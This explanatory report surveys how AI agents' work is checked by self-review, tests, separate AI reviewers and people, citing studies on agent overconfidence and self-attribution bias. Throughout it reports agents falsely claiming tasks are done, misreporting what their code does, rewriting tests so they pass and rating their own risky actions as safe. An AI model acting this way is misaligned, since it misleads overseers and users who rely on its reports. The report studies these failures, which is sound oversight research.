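# Can AI Agents Grade Their Own Work? Human Review, Automated Verification and Ways to Combine Them

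## What is being checked, and what do people disagree about?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file editor to work toward a goal over many steps. Asked to fix a bug, it can open the relevant files, change them, run the program, read the error messages and try again on its own. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, answer customers and do office work, and the agents produce this work faster than people can read it. Someone or something still has to verify it, which means judging whether a finished piece of work, or an action the agent is about to take, is correct and acceptable. People disagree about who or what should do this, partly because they use the word "verification" for several different jobs.

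### How an agent comes to report that it is done

A language model only produces text. A harness is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and sets the rules for when a task counts as finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a message for the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a response contains no tool call. The harness then shows the user the last message (Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for") and stops.

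So an agent is done when the model writes a message instead of another command. Anthropic's documentation for a rival product, *How the agent loop works*, gives an example in which the company's model, Claude, is asked to fix failing tests. Claude runs the tests, sees three failures, reads and edits the code, reruns the tests, and writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The harness then labels the run a "success", which the documentation defines as Claude finishing normally rather than hitting a spending limit or crashing. A test result supported Claude's message in this run, but a run that ended with an unsupported claim would get the same label.

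GitHub's documentation for its command-line agent describes a mechanical signal that the loop has ended and a semantic signal that "the model thinks it's done", but neither shows that the work is right.

Whether an agent's closing message is true depends on the state of a file or database, and nothing in the basic loop ensures that the two match. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where they don't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Some of the agent designs in Advani's material write a status to a database when they finish, and two of those write "success" regardless of what happened. Advani excluded those two from the analysis because a status that never varies carries no information.

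Asking an agent to recheck its work does not necessarily help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces a session in which a developer asked the agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that 10 of 10 items were in place and the feature worked end to end. The developer's next message was an error report showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed.

An agent can do real work and still report it falsely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user had asked to repair missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its code discarded every database command, because each one began with a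 comment. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can also report an unfinished task accurately, or finish a task and describe it wrongly. Whether the report is true and whether the task succeeded are therefore separate questions, and a checker can't answer either by reading only the report.

### Actions and outputs

Verification can cover an agent's actions or its output. An action check takes place before a tool call runs and determines whether the agent may, for example, delete a file, send an email or make a payment. An output check takes place after the agent has stopped and before anyone relies on the result. It determines whether a patch is right, for example, or whether a memo answers the question. In software, the output is usually a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that someone reviews before merging.

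Anthropic's toolkit lets operators check an agent's actions and its final result separately, using "hooks", which are pieces of the operator's own code that the harness runs at fixed points. Anthropic suggests using the hook that runs before a tool executes to block dangerous commands, and the one that runs when the agent finishes to validate the result. If a hook rejects a tool call, the command never runs. The model receives the refusal in place of the tool's output and usually tries another route or reports that it could not proceed. Operators can also settle many of these decisions in advance by letting the agent read files freely, approving file edits while holding back other commands, or leaving approvals to a second model that classifies each request.

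Checking an agent's actions and checking its outputs involve different questions and different conditions. A reviewer has to judge an action before it takes effect, and some effects, such as a deleted database or a sent email, are hard or impossible to reverse. With an output, the reviewer has more time and can run the program to compare what it does with the request. Rejecting an output often means only that the agent has to try again.

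An agent's actions can all pass review while its final result is wrong. For example, it can take only harmless steps and still produce a wrong patch. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of the interfaces through which agents control robots, states that "action-level feedback cannot substitute for task-level verification." That feedback reports whether each movement worked. Approval given before an action carries less information, so it is at least as poor a substitute. A correct result can also hide unacceptable actions. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right end state after skipping a required policy check or inventing a communication. A check on the end state alone would miss this. Evidence that a monitor reliably stops destructive commands is therefore not evidence that it can judge a patch, or vice versa.

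### Who or what does the checking

There are four ways to check an agent's work. In a self-check, the agent judges its own work in the same conversation. In a mechanical check, a program computes the verdict. The program may be a test suite, a type checker (which catches, for example, text used where a number belongs) or a proof checker. An AI reviewer is a separate model call in a fresh context, using either the same model as the agent or a different one. In a human review, a person judges the work.

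Real systems combine self-checks and mechanical checks. When an agent runs a test suite, the program computes pass or fail, but the agent chooses which tests to run, interprets the result and decides whether to stop. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, describes how the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, writes the code for a screen, starts the application, takes a screenshot and compares it with the request. Meiklejohn counts this as the agent checking itself, but considers it stronger than rereading the code because the agent examines a different representation of the work from the one it wrote.

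Meiklejohn also ranks the "structural gate", a check that work must pass before it can go any further, above checks that only advise. A gate is defined by what follows from the verdict, so any of the four checkers can serve as one. A gate makes a verdict harder to ignore, which helps only when the verdict is right.

Human oversight is usually divided into having a human in the loop and having a human on the loop. A human in the loop must approve the work or action before it goes ahead, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene, but the agent does not wait. Chiefmartec, a marketing-technology newsletter, makes the same distinction and adds a human "at the edge", who leaves routine cases to the agent. This last arrangement depends on escalation, which means passing an item from an automated check to a person.

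The vocabulary is older than language-model agents. In a 2012 report on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch defined on-the-loop weapons as robots that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them. It classed some of these weapons as effectively out of the loop because their supervision was so limited. Likewise, an office worker who can stop AI agents but has no time to look at what they are doing is on the loop in name only. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list both in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements among the ways to secure human oversight.

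The term "on the loop" causes confusion because *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) uses it for people who improve the harness, not for people who supervise agents. When a result is bad, Morris's human in the loop corrects it, while the human on the loop changes the specifications and quality checks that let it through. Someone can do the latter job well without watching any agent at work.

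### How good is a checker?

A checker can pass wrong work, which is a false acceptance, or reject or flag correct work, which is a false alarm. A stricter checker makes fewer false acceptances but more false alarms, and one that rejects everything makes no false acceptances at all.

How many of each a checker produces also depends on the base rate, the share of work that is correct before any checking. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct work and 30% of incorrect work. It checks 1,000 items from a weak agent, of which 350 are correct, and 1,000 from a strong agent, of which 950 are correct.

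| | 350 of 1,000 right | 950 of 1,000 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right work accepted | 315 | 855 |
| Wrong work accepted (false acceptances) | 195 | 15 |
| Total accepted | 510 | 870 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 38% | 1.7% |
| Right work rejected (false alarms) | 35 | 95 |
| Wrong work rejected | 455 | 35 |
| Share of rejections that are false alarms | 7% | 73% |

With the weak agent, nearly two in five accepted items are wrong, so anyone who needs correct work must check them all again and can't rely on the checker for the final decision. With the strong agent, under 2% of accepted items are wrong, which is good enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for payroll. The same checker produces both results. In each case, a pass multiplies the odds that an item is right by three (90% divided by 30%). The weak agent's odds of 350 to 650 become only about 1.6 to 1, while the strong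 agent's odds of 19 to 1 become 57 to 1.

The opposite is true of rejections. A person who reads everything the checker rejects from the strong agent will find that almost three-quarters of it was fine. Action checks probably have the same problem most of the time, since much of what an agent does is read files and run tests, and harmful commands should be rare among its tool calls.

Many checkers give a score or a percentage instead of a yes or no, so evaluating them requires two further measures. Calibration is how closely a checker's stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a checker is well calibrated, about 80% of the items it rates at 80% are right. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate right items from wrong ones. It is the chance that a random right item scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting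 as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

A checker can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. The weak agent is right 35% of the time, so a checker that answers "35%" to every item is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong work the same score. A checker that gives 99% to all right work and 98% to all wrong work has an AUROC of 1.0, even though its percentages for the wrong work are far too high.

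AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. For the checker in the table, it is 0.8 with either agent. The checker ranks 63% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer correctly (0.9 × 0.7) and ties another 34%, which count as half. So a checker with a respectable AUROC can have an error rate of either 38% or 1.7% in the work it accepts.

### The positions

Elena Kvochko, founder of Trustguard AI, told a business conference in June 2026, "You don't want AI to grade its own work." *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kvochko compared the alternative to a newsroom, where one agent writes and another, the editor, only looks for mistakes. Kvochko does not object to AI as a checker, but wants the writer and editor to be separate systems. An engineer at Anthropic who built such a pair gives a practical reason for separating them. The separate evaluator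 is still inclined to be generous, but making it skeptical proved far easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

In *Agentic Verification*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) seems at first to take the opposite view, writing that "if your agent can't verify its output, it's essentially guessing." An agent that can run a check will make a change, run the check, read the result and retry until it passes, before a person has looked at the work. Without a check, someone has to open the application, find the bugs and report them, which is slow and limits the work to what that person can review.

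But the checks Osmani has in mind are largely mechanical. They include end-to-end tests, which operate the software as a user would, and property-based tests, which generate many inputs to try to break a stated rule. The agent runs these tests, and a program determines whether the work passes. Osmani agrees with Kvochko about unaided self-grading, writing in *Long-running Agents* that models "reliably skew positive when they grade their own work." Their remaining disagreement is limited to work that no program can judge and tests that the agent itself can write or alter. Osmani (2026) warns in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* that an agent told to make a test pass may change the test.

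A third position is that agents produce too much work for people to check all of it. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, told the same conference that there is "so much work to audit, that you can't truly be accountable," as Oreskovic reports. Stewart would not have a person verify ten thousand lines of AI-written code, and expects teams to have agents imitate the processes that safety-critical industries developed for people. Osmani also thinks it is unrealistic for people to read all the code, and would have them focus their limited attention on the riskiest parts.

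The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that review is moving from people to machines, but he dislikes the change. *The Coming Loop* (2026) describes harnesses that check whether a task is finished when the model marks it "done", and send it back if it isn't. The person who used to do that review no longer has a clear role, and may lose the ability to explain the code without asking a machine.

The opposing view is that a person must answer for the result, however it was produced. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, the programmer Willison (2025) writes that "a computer can never be held accountable" and assigns accountability to the human in the loop. Willison accepts agents testing their own changes, but says developers who submit code must have seen it work and must include the proof. *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) reasons that somebody will have to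 answer for faulty software if it loses millions or kills someone. It argues that the model cannot, that its maker will say it never intended the model to be used without human supervision, and that the manager will not volunteer to take responsibility.

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley argues the opposite of the slogan. People hold computers to higher standards than they hold each other, and can monitor them more closely and correct them more invasively. Computers escape only social punishment, which Masley considers just a means to an end. This argument is good if accountability means preventing future errors, but it is weaker for a client who has already lost money because of an error and wants to know who will pay.

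Stewart and Willison are harder to reconcile. If there is too much work for anyone to audit, whoever signs for it takes responsibility for work that no person has read. Osmani proposes that "a human still owns what ships" but reviews evidence, such as test results, as well as the code. Willison also asks developers for evidence, but his developers have watched the program run, while Osmani's reviewer may be relying on evidence that the agent produced.

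## How accurately do agents judge their own finished work?

The simplest way to verify an agent's work is to ask the model that produced it. Researchers first tried this on short questions with known answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Without outside feedback, the review made the results worse. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. The older GPT-3.5 dropped from 76% to 42% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Earlier studies that found self-correction helped had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once it was right, so it couldn't change right answers into wrong ones. With the same help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K.

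In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problems, 100 of each, and let it criticize and revise its solutions for up to 15 rounds. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, no two connected points may share a color. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle in disguised wording. For comparison, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that is always right.

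| | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% |

GPT-4's main fault as a checker was rejecting correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the self-criticism loop discarded correct answers and ended on worse ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, where it rejected only 15% of correct plans, self-criticism helped. The content of the criticism mattered little. GPT-4 solved 44% of the coloring problems when Stechly and colleagues asked it the same question up to 25 times and let the program pick out a correct answer, more than it solved with any kind of feedback.

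Models have changed a great deal since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models work through a long chain of thought before they answer and learn in training to "recognize their mistakes", so some self-checking happens before anyone sees an answer. The old result does persist in small models. Kim's *SIEVE* tested six recent ones with 2 to 31 billion parameters on GSM8K, and simply asking them to check their own answers improved none of them. But results on puzzles and school problems are weak evidence of how well an agent judges its work after changing several files in a large code base.

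### How sure coding agents are of their patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. Tests hidden from the agents determined whether each patch worked. The agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and for each task a second call to the same model estimated the chance of success.

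This assessor worked under four conditions. Before the work began, it saw the task and the code base. During the work, it saw what the agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it saw the patch and could explore the changed code. The fourth condition was the same as the third but added an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The assessor could read files but not run tests.

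| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

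All three models overestimated their success rate by at least a factor of two, even after seeing the finished patch. An operator who knows that a stated 73% means a 35% chance of success can correct for this overconfidence. The low AUROCs are a more serious problem, because correcting the percentages doesn't change which patches score higher. Claude's AUROC of 0.55 means that its correct patches outscore its wrong ones only slightly more often than chance.

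If an operator had merged every patch that the assessor rated at 70% or higher after the ordinary review, and sent the rest to a person, they would have merged 72% of the failed patches in this study. The reverse mistake was much rarer. Across all the conditions, the assessors gave only 11% of successful attempts a chance of success below 30%.

The assessors separated good work from bad slightly better before the agent did the work than after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. For a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the assessor initially estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the exact name the browser engine expected. After reading a tidy patch, the assessor raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

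The pattern appears in all three models, but the evidence for it is weak. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, so the two could easily be equal, and either could be no better than guessing. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, which leaves few successes to compare with the failures. The overconfidence, however, is far too large for chance to explain.

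Estimates made during the work were lower but no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve than on tasks it went on to fail, so an operator who stepped in when confidence fell would have interrupted good runs as often as bad ones. Gemini's estimates became somewhat better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

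### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Telling the reviewer to look for faults brought every model's estimate closer to the truth. With the operator's 70% rule from above, it would have cut the share of failed patches that went through from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one patch that failed, an agent had added a field to the list of data that a library catalog fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave this small change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later step would drop the field from the response.

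Lower estimates aren't necessarily better informed, though. These agents failed most of the time, so anything that lowers an assessor's estimates will improve its calibration. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on wrong ones, so the search for bugs lowered its estimates almost equally for both. A simple statistical adjustment to its original estimates improved calibration much more than the new instructions did. Claude's estimates dropped by 8 points on correct patches and 16 on wrong ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. For these two models, the search does seem to have helped distinguish wrong patches from correct ones, although neither difference was statistically significant.

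Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining estimates. Taking the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the study, but also GPT's worst calibration. Polling all three models before the work would have given false reassurance, because in 87% of cases they agreed on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

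### Does it matter whose work it is?

Kaddour and colleagues never presented the patch to the assessor as its own earlier work, so they tested an AI reviewer rather than a true self-check. Self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate work more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own, could add to the overconfidence in a self-check.

To test whether models favor patches from their own family, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini assess each other's work on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models preferred GPT's patches, which did work more often on the full set of 100 tasks. A neutral judge would have preferred them too, so it is difficult to say how much self-preference contributed to GPT's higher scores for its own patches. Every pairing of judge and patch writer was overconfident,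 and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by looking only at which models accept wrong answers, using questions about medical images. For each of the six models tested, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model is in general and how convincing each model's errors are. Self-preference can therefore be substantial on one kind of task, even though it doesn't explain overconfidence about code.

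### Confidence in the agent's own conversation

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten OpenAI and Claude models attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its own chance of eventually succeeding after every tool call, and gave one more estimate after submitting its answer.

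All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped to distinguish those tasks from the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they were failing, and by the later steps it distinguished the two groups less well than at the start. Asking several of the Sonnet models to reflect on the submitted answer reversed some of this decline. Only four of the ten models could distinguish success from failure significantly better after finishing than after their first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

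Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's confidence rose during a task, while Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus's fell. This may be because Barkan's agents were judging their own progress, while Kaddour's assessor was judging another agent's and had been told to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time, even though it could see its earlier failures in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and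 roughly broke even. Sonnet barely improved at recognizing which contracts it could complete, but it became more selective overall, which helped because a failure cost as much as a success paid.

The results are less bleak than Kaddour's in one respect, because most models asked in advance about 1,140 short Python tasks could predict better than chance which ones they could solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

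### Choosing among several attempts

Even when choosing among several of its own answers, an agent may miss a right one. Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can grade them without error. GPT-5.4-mini answered each problem eight times and then chose one of its answers. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a right answer on only 36 (41.9%), passing over a right answer on the other 11.

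In Jain's comparison, GPT-5.4-mini captured 36% of the gain a perfect selector would have made over a single attempt, and Gemini-3.5-flash captured 43%. Taking the most common answer didn't solve the problem either, because a model's wrong answers can outnumber its right ones.

Compared with letting the model choose for itself, a stronger verifier from another model family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. The test had only 86 problems, so these differences amount to three problems and two problems. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimates of its size are unreliable.

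Jain also reports that the gap between finding correct answers and choosing them was larger for the model that found more, and calls this gap a structural ceiling on self-improvement. Two models are too few to show a trend, and a model that finds more correct answers also has more that it can fail to choose. If the gap did persist as models improved, systems that learn from answers they picked themselves would be learning from many of their own mistakes.

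### When revision pays

The most favorable broad survey, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), used the CorrectBench benchmark to compare 11 correction methods on commonsense, mathematics and coding questions. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy from 75% to 82% on the MATH dataset and from 86% to 92% on GSM8K, the same problems on which GPT-4 had got worse in 2023. Results varied greatly by method. Reflexion lowered accuracy on five of six datasets when the model had no outside tools, but raised it on all six when the model had them.

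The largest gain, on the difficult science questions in GPQA, needs more caution. Self-Refine raised average accuracy there from 19% to 41%, but GPQA normally offers four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first prompt was somehow holding the models back, and the second pass may have fixed that problem rather than any errors in reasoning. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem in an earlier study. With that study's original instructions for a writing task, first answers scored 53% and revised ones 61%. With clearer instructions, first answers scored 82% and revision lowered the score to 75%.

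Tie and colleagues also measured how revision affects right and wrong answers separately. On three of the harder datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised its answers using Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its own draft. It corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At those rates, revision improves an agent's total only if fewer than about 84% of its answers were right to begin with. An agent that starts with 350 of 1,000 answers right would fix 265 and spoil 26, ending with 589 right. An agent that starts with 950 right would fix 20 and spoil 71, ending with 899.

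Real correction rates will change as the work gets easier, but the arithmetic helps to reconcile studies that seem to disagree. GPT-4 had little to gain when Huang and colleagues asked it to reconsider its GSM8K answers, because 95.5% were already correct. The arithmetic also fits another result from Tie and colleagues, who found that extra rounds of correction changed the strong DeepSeek-V3 model's scores only slightly on most tasks. They think such models already do much of this checking before they answer.

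### Training models to grade themselves

The studies above mostly asked an existing model to check itself, but a developer can also train a model to do this well. The most detailed account is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. When they asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found the flaws.

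Shao and colleagues built the verifier first. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with small errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and a score determines which ones it becomes more likely to repeat. The closer the verifier's grade was to the mathematician's, the higher its score. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right grade while reporting errors that weren't there, so the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real.

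Then they trained the proof writer to write a proof followed by a grade for it, and rewarded both. The proof's quality counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. If the written assessment is otherwise sound, the formula gives these rewards:

| The proof | The model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
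| Correct | 1 | 1 |

A model that can't solve a problem now does better by admitting it than by bluffing. It does better still by finding and fixing the error before it finishes, which is the behavior Shao and colleagues wanted.

The training seems to have worked. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model wrote and revised proofs in 32 separate runs per problem, ending each run when it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. The proofs it rated highest were significantly better than its average proof, and more rounds of revision led to better proofs. However, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs, so the test would not have revealed errors that both the model and the verifier miss.

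Human graders provide stronger evidence. For the hardest competitions, the same model wrote a pool of proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. The coding agents lacked this ability to judge their own work, although the model needed a great many checks per proof.

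MaxProof, a more recent mathematics system, uses a similar loop. It generates many proofs, collects criticism of each and makes targeted repairs, according to the software newsletter Engineer's Codex. It stops early only if two proofs independently receive full marks, since a single perfect score might be a checking error. If the scores are close, it picks the winner through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. It solved hard Olympiad problems only in rounds 7 to 10, so the checking guided the search to solutions the first attempts had missed.

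Learning to check its work may also make a model better at doing it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to produce solutions, and sometimes better. They reached their answers with much shorter reasoning and fewer unproductive rechecks.

### Why training needs something to score against

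Training that rewards only the final answer does little to teach a model to assess itself honestly, because the reward is the same whether the model expresses confidence or doubt. Shao and colleagues observed that models trained this way often declared invalid proofs valid. Self-assessment improves when the reward depends on whether the model's verdict on its work is correct, which requires the developer to know the correct verdict, at least for the training examples.

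An answer key is enough to grade competition mathematics with numerical answers. For written proofs, DeepSeek first had to pay mathematicians to do the grading. It could later automate this by running many verifications of each new proof and having a meta-verifier check any faults they reported. A proof got full marks only if no verification found a genuine fault, and DeepSeek sent unclear cases to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this method replaced human grading entirely. It works because confirming a reported error in a proof is easier than finding it.

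Much of what agents produce, such as a market analysis or a reply to an upset customer, has no answer key. Tests can score a patch, within limits, and Kaddour and colleagues propose training assessors on the results. But they point out that other kinds of agent work would require expensive human labels or substitutes that might not capture real success. A developer could reward the model for agreeing with human ratings of such work, but the model would then learn to predict what raters approve of, including work whose mistakes they overlook. A model that has learned to judge its proofs critically also may not judge its memos as critically.

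### False claims of completion in 2026

The coding agents in Kaddour's study are now about a year old, and Anthropic has since reported progress on a closely related fault, claiming that unfinished work is done. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "falsely claim to have completed tasks" or to ignore explicit constraints. This evidence comes from Anthropic's automated audit of its own model.

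However, an agent can report honestly and still misjudge its work. Training might discourage an agent from claiming a step it skipped, but one that misread the task and produced a wrong patch can report in good faith that the patch works. Most of the failures that Kaddour and colleagues measured could be of this kind, in which case more honest reporting would not reduce them. Honesty also improves unevenly. The same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

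## Why do agents go easy on their own work?

An agent may approve its own faulty work because it doesn't know enough to see the fault, or because it is more lenient when the work is its own. The remedy depends on the cause, because reviewing the work in a new conversation might make the same model less lenient but wouldn't give it the knowledge it lacks. To tell the two causes apart, researchers keep the work the same and change only who appears to have produced it.

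### Self-attribution bias

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used this structure to test ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main experiments, a model first produced something, such as a code patch, and then rated it from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk. The model either wrote and rated the patch in a single response, or rated it at the user's request after the patch appeared as the model's previous turn. For comparison, the model also rated the patch in a new conversation, where the patch appeared in a user's message with nothing to suggest who had written it.

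One dataset used real software issues from SWE-bench, where tests determined which patches were correct. In another, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and asked for insecure changes, then kept only the patches in which the model had made them. Other scenarios involved phishing emails, fake virus warnings and an office assistant that could leak confidential documents.

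When the model rated the SWE-bench patches in a fresh context, a wrong patch outscored a correct one in about 1 of every 100 pairs (AUROC 0.99). This rose to about 8 in 100 when the patch was in the model's previous turn (0.92) and about 11 in 100 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response (0.89). Wrong patches became harder to tell from correct ones because their ratings rose more.

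The drop is more informative than the starting point. Kaddour's assessors also worked in fresh contexts but did little better than chance, so the patches in this experiment were probably much easier to judge.

In one of the security tests, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in which a model rated its own action as riskier were a fifth to a tenth as common.

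Something about a model's own output seems to inflate its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the rater's previous turn, the inflation often vanished. If the only cause were that a follow-up question reads as a milder request than a new one, ratings should have risen whoever wrote the patch. The model may recognize its own output, but nobody has yet identified the mechanism. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias.

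In a fresh context, telling a model that it or another model had written an insecure patch also had little effect, usually moving its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. A later experiment seems to conflict with this result. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate the selections. Since every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, writing style could not reveal the author. All ten gave higher scores to selections labeled "your own selection" than to those labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true.

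The average difference was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the range. This is close to the half-point on a ten-point scale that Khullar and colleagues regarded as small. The two results are therefore compatible. Labels have a modest effect, while presenting work in the model's own turn can have a much larger one. Labels may also matter more when the judgment depends on taste. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

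Agents may go easy on their own work partly because they tend to stick with an answer they can see they have already given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's small Gemma 3 12B model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first choice, but only 13.1% of the time when it could. When the researchers replaced its answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, it switched 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying the visible answer. Contrary advice also moved its confidence at least twice as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. A model like this tends to keep its answer when left to review it alone, but an outside objection can easily make it change even a right one.

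### Why tests on fixed examples overrate self-checks

Developers usually test a self-check by collecting actions known to be good or bad, inserting them into the conversation as the agent's own, and seeing how well the agent rates them. These actions typically come from people or other models, so the test removes the condition that produces most of the bias, which is that the agent generated the action itself.

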